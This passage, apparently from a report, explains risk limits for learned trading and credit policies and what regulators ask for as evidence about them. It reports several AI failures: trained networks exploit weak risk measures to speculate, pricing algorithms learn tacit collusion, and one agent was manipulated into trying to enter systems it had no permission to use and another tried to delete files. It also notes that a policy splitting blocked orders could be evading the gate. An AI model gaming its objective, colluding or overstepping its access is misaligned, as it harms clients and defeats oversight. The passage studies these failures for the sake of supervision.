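Some methods deliberately approve riskier applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a policy that does this in a simulated lending market. The policy makes the approved group more like the rejected one so that the lender can measure unfairness more accurately. This may help later applicants from the same groups, but with real loans, the people approved for this purpose would bear the risk of default.

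The lender can take on more of the cost, for example by cancelling the remaining debt of test borrowers who default. If this raised its loss on a default from £600 to £750, the expected loss per loan would rise to £97.50 and the budget would cover 410 loans instead of 666, still more than the 240 in the example. But borrowers who knew about the cancellation beforehand might default more often, which would make the test overstate the risk of ordinary loans. The fair-lending rules described earlier also bar the lender from using race or sex to choose test applicants. The lender should apply its hard limit on repayments relative to income to test loans as well, so that the test includes people with thin records but not those who plainly can't afford the payments.

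## How risk limits change behaviour and markets

A policy can stay within a risk limit every day and still take the kind of risk the limit was meant to prevent. When many firms follow similar limits, their trading can also change the market conditions the limits depend on.

### A bet with no value-at-risk

Suppose a bet gains £1 with probability 99.1% and loses £100 otherwise, for an average gain of about 9p. The chance of a loss is only 0.9%, so the bet's 1% VaR (often called 99% VaR) shows no loss. The worst 1% of results is made up of the 0.9% that lose £100 and another 0.1% that gain £1, so the expected shortfall is

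(0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1) / 1 = £89.90.

Selling options that pay out only in a crash produces a similar pattern of small, regular gains and rare, large losses.

A VaR limit does not cap the size of this bet. At a million times the original stake, the expected profit is £91,000 and the possible loss is £100 million, but VaR still shows no loss. Training a policy to maximise profit under a VaR limit therefore favours the largest stake available. An expected-shortfall limit of £1,000 would cap the bet at about 11 times the original stake.

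Backtesting gives little protection, because it counts exceptions without measuring their size. A bank that made the bet once a day would have about a 92% chance of recording four or fewer exceptions in 250 days, and the Basel standard imposes no consequences for that number.

### Basak and Shapiro's investor

An investor can create a similar pattern by trading ordinary shares. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, published in 2001, worked out the best strategy for an investor who must keep final wealth W above a floor F with a stated probability:

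P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

The investor values each extra pound less than the one before. Trading is continuous and free, prices don't jump, and the investor's orders don't move them. The market is also *complete*, meaning trading can produce any pattern of final wealth the investor can afford. The limit applies only at the end of the period.

Insurance against a crash costs a lot relative to the crash's probability, so the investor insures against moderately bad markets, keeping final wealth there at exactly F, and leaves the worst markets, whose total probability is exactly α, uninsured. Paying for the insurance leaves less wealth in every other market, including the worst ones.

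The table applies their formula to a £100 million fund with a floor of £90 million, an α of 1% and a one-year horizon. It uses one of their parameter sets, under which the investor borrows to buy shares, so the swings are large. Each row gives one example from a range of market conditions.

| Market | Probability of range | Final value, no limit | Final value, VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | £167m | £149m |
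| Moderately bad | 37% | £67m | £90m |
| Worst | 1% | £40m | £36m |

The limit cuts the chance of finishing below £90 million from about 28% to 1%, but it makes losses in the worst markets slightly larger. Across the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, these losses were 1% to 10% larger than with no limit.

They also studied a limit on the average shortfall below the floor, with more weight on shortfalls that are expensive to insure. Under this limit, the investor partly insures against the worst markets as well. Losses in those markets were often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the shortfall limit, though the ratio depends on how tight the shortfall limit is.

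### Daily limits and traders who don't bear the losses

Trading desks usually check VaR every day. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) modelled a VaR limit that the firm keeps re-evaluating. They found that the trader always takes less risk than without a limit and is less likely to suffer an extreme loss. In their model, limits on VaR and expected shortfall are also interchangeable.

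When returns are normally distributed, the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the expected shortfall is 2.67, so a VaR limit of $10 million is equivalent to an expected-shortfall limit of about $11.5 million. Both limits cap the size of the position. But this equivalence doesn't hold for bets like the first one in this section, so daily checks don't make VaR safe for a policy that can sell options.

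Other changes to the model also weaken Basak and Shapiro's result. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that when prices can jump, the investor insures more fully against bad outcomes. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis, found that adding a check partway through the period reduces extreme risk-taking, and that limits on expected losses do this better than VaR limits.

Expected shortfall can also fail to restrain a trader who doesn't bear the largest losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argue that neither it nor value at risk restrains traders who care little about how large an extreme loss is. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the problem to scaling. Doubling a position doubles its expected shortfall, so if a position's expected shortfall is zero or negative, increasing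 its size never makes the figure positive.

A trade that loses £100 with probability 0.1% and gains £12 otherwise has an average gain of 80p over its worst 1% of results, so an expected-shortfall limit allows any amount of it. Real markets seldom offer such generous odds, but the limit also fails in the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of share prices.

A learned policy can have the same incentives as such a trader. If a simulator ends each episode when the account reaches zero, a loss of ten times the account reduces the policy's reward no more than a loss of the whole account. The simulator should therefore count the full loss. Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting risk with a second utility function, chosen by the risk manager, that gives more weight to each further pound of loss. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that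 VaR and expected shortfall limits become effective again if they apply throughout the trading period.

### What learned policies do

Research on *deep hedging* provides the closest evidence on learned policies. A bank that has sold a call option can offset some of its risk by holding the underlying shares. *Delta hedging* sets the size of that holding according to how much the option's price changes when the share price moves. Deep hedging instead trains a neural network to choose the holding that minimises a risk measure.

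In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 400,000 simulated price paths to hedge an option initially worth 3.16. The networks minimised expected shortfall, the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The researchers varied that share and compared each network's trades with delta hedging on 100,000 new paths.

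| Worst outcomes averaged | Correlation with delta hedge | Average profit from the difference in trades |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| 50% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| 15% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.97 | −0.37 |

When the average covered half or more of the outcomes, it included enough gains to make speculation worthwhile, so the network largely abandoned hedging and took positions with high average profits and a risk of very large losses. The network hedged when the average covered only the worst 15% of outcomes or less. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) likewise found no sign of speculation in a network trained on the worst 5%.

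The experiments show that a network can learn to exploit a badly chosen risk measure. These networks minimised risk and had no VaR limit, so the experiments don't show whether a profit-seeking policy with such a limit would behave like Basak and Shapiro's investor. A firm can test its own policy by adding the £1-or-£100 bet to the simulator and measuring how much of it the policy takes.

### The error that expected shortfall still carries

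Expected shortfall depends on the size of rare losses, so a few more or fewer of them in the data can change the estimate a lot. A record of 1,000 of the £1-or-£100 bets should contain about nine losses. If it happens to contain six, the estimated expected shortfall is £59.60, and if it contains ten or more, the estimate is £100.

Training makes this worse because it favours positions with low *estimated* risk, including some whose losses are missing from the data by chance. Tangri and Calliess found that estimates based on counting breaches or averaging the largest losses become unreliable when breaches are rare. The remaining risk therefore becomes harder to measure as a policy learns to stay within its limit.

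*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to address the shortage of data. It fits a curve to the losses above a high threshold, uses the curve to estimate the tail, and trains a neural network on the result. This makes better use of the few large losses available, but the estimate is reliable only if the curve still holds beyond the largest loss in the data.

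### When every firm has to sell

Even a perfectly measured limit can cause trouble when many firms use it. With normally distributed returns,

VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position.

Under a $10 million limit, a firm can hold $429 million of shares when daily volatility is 1%, but only $215 million when it is 2%. If volatility doubles, every firm at its limit must sell half its position, even if its managers think the price is already too low. An expected-shortfall limit has the same effect.

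The sales can raise volatility further. Suppose 20 firms are at this limit, bad news raises volatility from 1% to 1.25%, and each $1 billion the firms sell adds another 0.1 percentage points.

| Round | Daily volatility | Largest position per firm | Total sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | $343m | $1.7bn |
| 2 | 1.42% | $302m | $2.5bn |
| 3 | 1.50% | $285m | $2.9bn |
| Eventually | 1.56% | $276m | $3.1bn |

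The feedback increases total sales by about 80%. If volatility instead falls to 0.5%, the limit rises and each firm may hold $858 million. Such a limit is *procyclical*, because it allows the largest positions in calm periods and forces sales in turbulent ones. If a firm is at its limit, proving that its policy always complies also proves that it will sell when volatility rises.

Economic models give different results for the overall effect of risk limits. Daníelsson and Zigrand (2003) found that VaR-based regulation can reduce the risk to the financial system, but with higher volatility, lower liquidity and prices that move together more. In some cases it can increase that risk. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that investors with VaR limits tend to reduce volatility, though they sometimes make extreme losses more likely.

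Basak and Shapiro found lower volatility in rising markets and higher volatility in falling ones. The investor in their model buys more shares after a fall, hoping to get back above the floor by the end of the period, so forced sales do not explain the result. How often the firm checks the limit therefore affects whether it buys or sells in a falling market.

Links between firms can also offset the benefit of individual limits. Bourlès, Deroïan and colleagues (2025) modelled institutions that own shares in one another, each keeping its own probability of default at a target. Closer links led the institutions to take more risk, and expected shortfall rose.

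### A simulated run on a fund

Learned agents may also sell together without any common limit. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper from May 2026, simulated a run on a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 choose whether to redeem their shares early for 1 or stay. Each early redemption costs the fund 1.25, because it has to sell assets at a discount. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

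2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.13 if ten investors redeem but only 0.90 if 25 do. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above 0.77, staying is. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places first with Q-learning agents, trained over 500,000 episodes, and then with copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1. In a second version, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. In a third, each investor received a slightly different estimate of θ.

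| Version | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payoff | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Fund may default | Redemptions continue up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Different estimates of θ | Some redeem, more than theory predicts when estimates are noisy | Close to theory |

The Q-learning agents redeemed too often because they overreacted to defaults. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. With the learning rate in the experiment, each default multiplies an agent's estimate of that value by 0.9, so five in a row cut it from 1.6 to 0.94, less than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems except when it explores, and it explores less as training goes on, so it may never correct its estimate.

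A lower learning rate only delayed the problem. Reducing the loss in a default helped more. When investors who stayed got back 0.75 in a default, the agents no longer redeemed at values of θ where staying was always better, at least within the training period.

The language-model results are evidence against the simplest herding worry, that copies of one model will all act alike. Given identical prompts, the copies formed different beliefs about one another and made different choices. Different estimates of θ also kept the Q-learning agents from all redeeming together. But the experiment covers only one language model and one simple game, with no market prices or risk limits.

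### Breeden's speech and Project Logos

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She raised market-wide switches that would limit or stop trading as a question for research, not as a proposed rule. The same research could examine whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals.

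The Bank of England is doing some of this work with the Deutsche Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they will also study behaviour under stress and possible interventions. The June description lists the project as ongoing and gives no results.

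### Collusion between learning traders

Learning agents can also coordinate at other people's expense. In *tacit collusion*, competitors keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two dealers split trading in a million shares a day equally, and each earns a margin of 4p a share, or £20,000 a day. If one cuts its margin to 3p, it wins all the business and earns £30,000 a day. The other then matches the cut, and both earn £15,000 a day. Two days of matched margins cancel the first dealer's £10,000 gain, and every further day leaves it worse off than if it had not made the cut. A policy that observes its rival's prices can learn from such episodes to keep its margin at 4p.

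Anand and colleagues summarise experiments in which algorithms learned to collude. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning algorithms reliably did so in a simple model of price competition. Colliard, Dou and their colleagues later found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets, as did Cont and Xiong with deep reinforcement learning, and Fish and colleagues with language models that set prices. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts this "win-win" collusion with the fund run, where coordination left the agents worse off.

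These results come from simulations, so they don't show that learned policies collude in real markets. But if policies did collude, limits on size or loss would not stop them. Both dealers in the example can keep every order, position and VaR figure within its limit while investors pay too much. A firm could test for collusion by running its policy against copies of itself and checking whether margins stay well above costs. But collusion raises the firm's profit, so it has little commercial reason to run the test, and supervisors may have to require it or run it themselves.

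### Softening the effects

Firms can reduce simultaneous selling by using different limits. If some estimate volatility from the past month and others from the past year, they won't all have to sell on the same day. This is easier to arrange when firms build their own models than when many of them buy the same one.

Keeping a buffer below the limit also reduces forced selling. A firm that normally uses only $6 million of its $10 million VaR limit holds $258 million at 1% volatility. If volatility doubles, it has to sell $43 million, compared with $215 million if it had been using the full limit. But the software must let the firm use the buffer. If the firm programs the $6 million figure as a hard limit, it will still have to sell half its position when volatility doubles.

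Slower adjustment spreads the sales out. Suppose the firm's volatility estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the current level each day. When volatility jumps from 1% to 2%, the estimate rises to 1.1% on the first day, and a firm at its limit sells only $39 million. If the market calms within a few days, the firm avoids most of the selling. In the meantime it carries more risk than the limit is meant to allow, because the true VaR of its remaining $390 million is about $18 million.

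Market-wide circuit breakers work whatever kind of agent is selling, which is why Anand and colleagues recommend them. They can stop a brief spiral and give people time to find a fault, whereas a firm's own kill switch stops only that firm's orders. But a halt doesn't bring a firm back within its VaR limit. If the firm still has to sell to meet the limit when trading resumes, the selling starts again, so halts work best alongside buffers or slower adjustment.

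There is also a case that existing rules are enough. Breeden's (2026) *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a 1 April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, described the current rules as flexible, focused on outcomes and welcomed by industry. The evidence suggested that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, though she warned that the risks could grow rapidly. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported that the committee had criticised a "wait-and-see approach" that it said exposed the public to serious harm.

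By June, Breeden was saying that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", which Reuters described as a potential shift in the Bank's approach. The case for existing tools is strongest for sudden selling, since buffers and trading halts apply whether people or learned policies are selling. It is weaker for collusion, which can continue for months in a calm market without triggering a risk limit or a halt.

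## What supervisors require as evidence for a learned system

Supervisors can't inspect every order or loan, so they rely on the evidence firms keep about their systems. A proof that a limit holds can be part of that evidence. Its weight depends on which part of the system it covers and what the supervisor wants to know.

### The American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on models that American banks had used since 2011. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover hedge funds or nonbank lenders.

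SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic, rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, but it covers other kinds of AI.

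| Part of a bank's system | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Network that predicts the probability of default | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning policy that slices orders | Probably |
| Check that an order is at most 10,000 shares | No |
| Check that a desk's expected shortfall is at most $100,000 | Probably, because a model estimates the shortfall |
| Language-model agent that proposes trades | No |

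Two of these answers are debatable. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", and a bank could apply the word to a reinforcement learning policy that sends orders without human approval. The word more naturally describes agents built on language models, and a bank that used the broader reading would be exempting one of its riskier models from validation. The expected-shortfall check is deterministic, but the number it tests comes from a statistical theory. Similarly, a price collar fixed at 5% is a plain rule, but one set at four standard deviations of recent price changes relies on statistics.

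The guidance therefore leaves out most of the parts that are easiest to prove correct. A monotone credit score is the main exception, because the guidance covers it as a model and the lender can still prove something about it.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models on the day SR 26-2 was issued (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

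### Three tests of a model

The guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A bank might prove that its credit score never treats an applicant with more missed payments as safer.

A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions, data and development tests. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, as with a neural network, reviewers can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The proof helps in this review by ruling out one kind of design error.

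Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted an 8% default rate on 1,000 loans, or 80 defaults, and there were 110. If defaults are independent, the chance of a gap that large is below one in a thousand, so the model is almost certainly underestimating risk. The proof can't be used to detect this error, because a score can rise with every missed payment and still understate everyone's risk.

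Monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. The model's accuracy needs monitoring, but the monotonicity proof does not until someone changes the model.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, Federal Reserve guidance suggests extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. The guidance also ties the rigour of a review to the model's purpose and its exposure, which is how much business depends on its output. Suppose a bank with $40 billion of loans sets a hard limit of $20 million on a new model's lending and checks the running total before each approval. A proof that the total can't pass $20 million supports a lighter first review, because the exposure can't exceed 0.05% of the loan book. The bank would need a fuller review before raising the limit.

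Validation also requires "effective challenge," the guidance's term for criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. A proof checker can confirm every step of a proof, but someone who can read the formal statement and didn't write it needs to judge whether the bank proved the right one. A validation team trained in statistics may not have such a reviewer.

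### Agents outside the guidance

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the American government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

Examiners are to judge risk by the consequences of failure, the autonomy of the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. So a program can be too simple to count as a model under SR 26-2 and still attract an examiner's attention because it can move money.

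Real-time credit decisions are among the higher-consequence uses of AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it does indicate what examiners may look for. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that one-off validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary from run to run, or whose behaviour changes with new prompts or a supplier's updates.

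Examiners were already asking in October what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve their actions, whether banks can audit their decisions, and how banks can shut them down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A gate outside the agent gives a bank much of the answer, because it holds the limits, logs every order and can block new ones.

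More formal guidance may follow. In April the three regulators said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but it is about IT examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

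### Retesting in the European Union

The EU regulation RTS 6 requires trading firms to retest an algorithm after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The firm must approve, timestamp and record each change.

ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. "Consider" is weak wording, but a firm retrains a policy to change its behaviour, so it would struggle to argue that the change wasn't material. Changing the thresholds of a risk control is a separate item on the list, so a firm that retrains its policy and raises its order cap in the same week has made two changes and should look at each.

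Small recalibrations can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains its execution policy every week, and each retraining raises the average order size by 2%. The firm retests the policy only if the average has moved by more than 10%. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it never retests, even though the average order is 2.8 times as large after a year. If it instead compares each version with the last one it tested, it retests in the fifth week.

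RTS 6 also requires a yearly self-assessment and a validation report, which cover the firm's algorithms, governance, business continuity and overall compliance. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and give reasons for their conclusions, and it wants national supervisors to check how the assessment deals with AI. The firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A proof about the gate would strengthen the report's section on pre-trade controls, but it would not help the firm explain why its policy sold quickly on one day and slowly on the next.

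The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats credit and trading differently. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, govern the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. For credit scoring, the provider carries out that assessment itself. Models that score only companies aren't in this category, and neither is algorithmic trading at present, but ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

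The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### When an agent must ask a person

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 voluntary practices for adopting AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a July presentation of the draft, describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard.

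In its final version, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The June draft gave financial transactions above certain thresholds as an example, TechCentral (2026) reported. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

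A firm can write these triggers as precisely as an order limit. A lender might require approval if

- the loan is above £25,000,
- the predicted default probability is between 10% and 13%, just below break-even for the lender in the first section, or
- someone has changed the agent's tools or prompts since its last test.

The third trigger responds to another warning in the final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Software outside the agent should evaluate all three triggers. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's report describes a life insurer whose tests showed that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

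With the triggers in code, the lender could prove that no such loan goes out without a recorded approval, but not that the person read the application. To check this, it could mix in some test applications that staff should reject and count how many they approve.

### What the FCA found in British firms

Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. It proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Some also had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. Others did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*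 (2026). The examples are illustrative, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes, so they don't show how common these failings are.

The FCA is also concerned about firms that explain how a model works without demonstrating good outcomes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). A lender that submitted only a monotonicity proof would be open to this criticism, because a proof about the score does not show what happens to customers.

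For agents, the FCA wants assurance to be continuous and conditional. A firm could do this by approving an agent only while stated conditions hold, such as an unchanged model version, unchanged tools and a rejection rate at the gate below 2%. A proof suits this arrangement because it depends on definite assumptions, and the firm can turn each one into a condition that software checks daily.

### A retrained policy behind a proved limit

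Suppose a bank uses a learned policy to sell shares for its European clients. Every order goes through a gate. The bank has proved that the gate never releases an order for more than 10,000 shares and never lets the slices total more than the parent order. The bank then retrains the policy on newer data but does not change the gate.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof of the gate's limits | Keep |
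| Check that every order goes through the approved gate | Repeat, because staff have installed new software |
| Proof of a property of the policy's network | Redo |
| Tests of the policy's behaviour and trading costs | Redo |
| Capacity test of the gate | Redo if the policy sends more messages |
| Reasons for choosing 10,000 shares | Review |
| Thresholds for monitoring alerts | Review |

The proof of the gate still holds after the network is updated because it covers every possible order, including orders from a policy that picks sizes at random. ESMA prefers firms to code hard limits into the algorithm where possible. A bank that has done so should confirm that the update changed only the network's fitted parameters and not the code for the limit.

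Capacity is easier to overlook. RTS 6 requires a firm's systems to cope with twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Suppose the old policy sold 200,000 shares in 40 slices of 5,000, and the new one sells them in 200 slices of 1,000. Each slice is well inside the limit, but the new policy sends five times as many orders. A gate the bank tested at twice the old peak could fall behind, or its limit on messages could block part of the sale. The proof covers neither problem because it concerns which orders the gate releases, not how fast it works.

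The proof also doesn't guarantee that the client's sale is completed. Suppose instead that the new policy waits longer and, with five minutes left, submits the last 60,000 shares as four sell orders of 15,000. The gate correctly rejects all four, and the client still holds 60,000 shares at the close. The policy could split the rejected orders into smaller ones, but that may count as evading the block. The bank can find this problem beforehand by testing the policy and the gate together in a simulator, but not by testing each separately.

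Results from live trading take the longest to replace. In the earlier example, detecting a saving of one basis point took about 14,000 orders under each policy. A bank with 500 client orders a week would need 28 weeks, so if it retrained monthly, it would never have enough results for any single version. It can pool the results of successive versions and validate the retraining procedure as a whole. It can also run each version on a fixed set of test cases and have staff review any version whose orders differ too much from those of the last fully tested version.

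SR 26-2 would allow such an arrangement in the United States, because it lets the timing and depth of validation depend on how often a model changes. In the EU, the bank would have to show that its automatic tests amount to the retesting RTS 6 requires.

### Whether proofs should count as evidence

SR 26-2 does not mention formal proof, but it leaves the choice of methods to the bank, so it does not prevent a bank from submitting one.

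The best argument for accepting a proof is that testing gives much weaker evidence about rare breaches. If a bank replays 10,000 past orders and none breaks the limit, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below 0.03%. At a million orders a day, that allows up to 300 breaches a day. The estimate also assumes that future orders will resemble past ones, and they may not after retraining.

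A proof is also easier for an outsider to check than most of a bank's evidence. A supervisor with the code, the formal statement and the proof can rerun the proof checker and get the same result. To repeat a backtest, the supervisor needs the bank's data and has to know many of the bank's choices, such as which days it left out.

Critics can reply that a proof covers very little of what a supervisor needs to know. It helps with conceptual soundness but contributes nothing to outcomes analysis. It also depends on the inputs being accurate and the formal statement matching the rule. A lender might have a valid proof that no approved loan has repayments above 40% of stated income and still lend to people who can't afford the repayments, because applicants overstated their incomes and the lender didn't verify them.

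Validation teams have limited time, so a bank that spends months proving that a one-line comparison works may neglect a data error that affects thousands of customers. A board may also find a mathematical proof more reassuring than it should.

These objections justify limiting what a proof counts for, but not ignoring it. A supervisor could accept a proof in place of most testing of the exact property it covers, if the firm also supplies evidence for the proof's assumptions, such as the results of the reconciliations and software checks described earlier. The firm should still have to provide just as much evidence about outcomes. The supervisor could then spend less time on whether orders stay below 10,000 shares, and more on why the bank chose that limit and how well the policy serves its clients.
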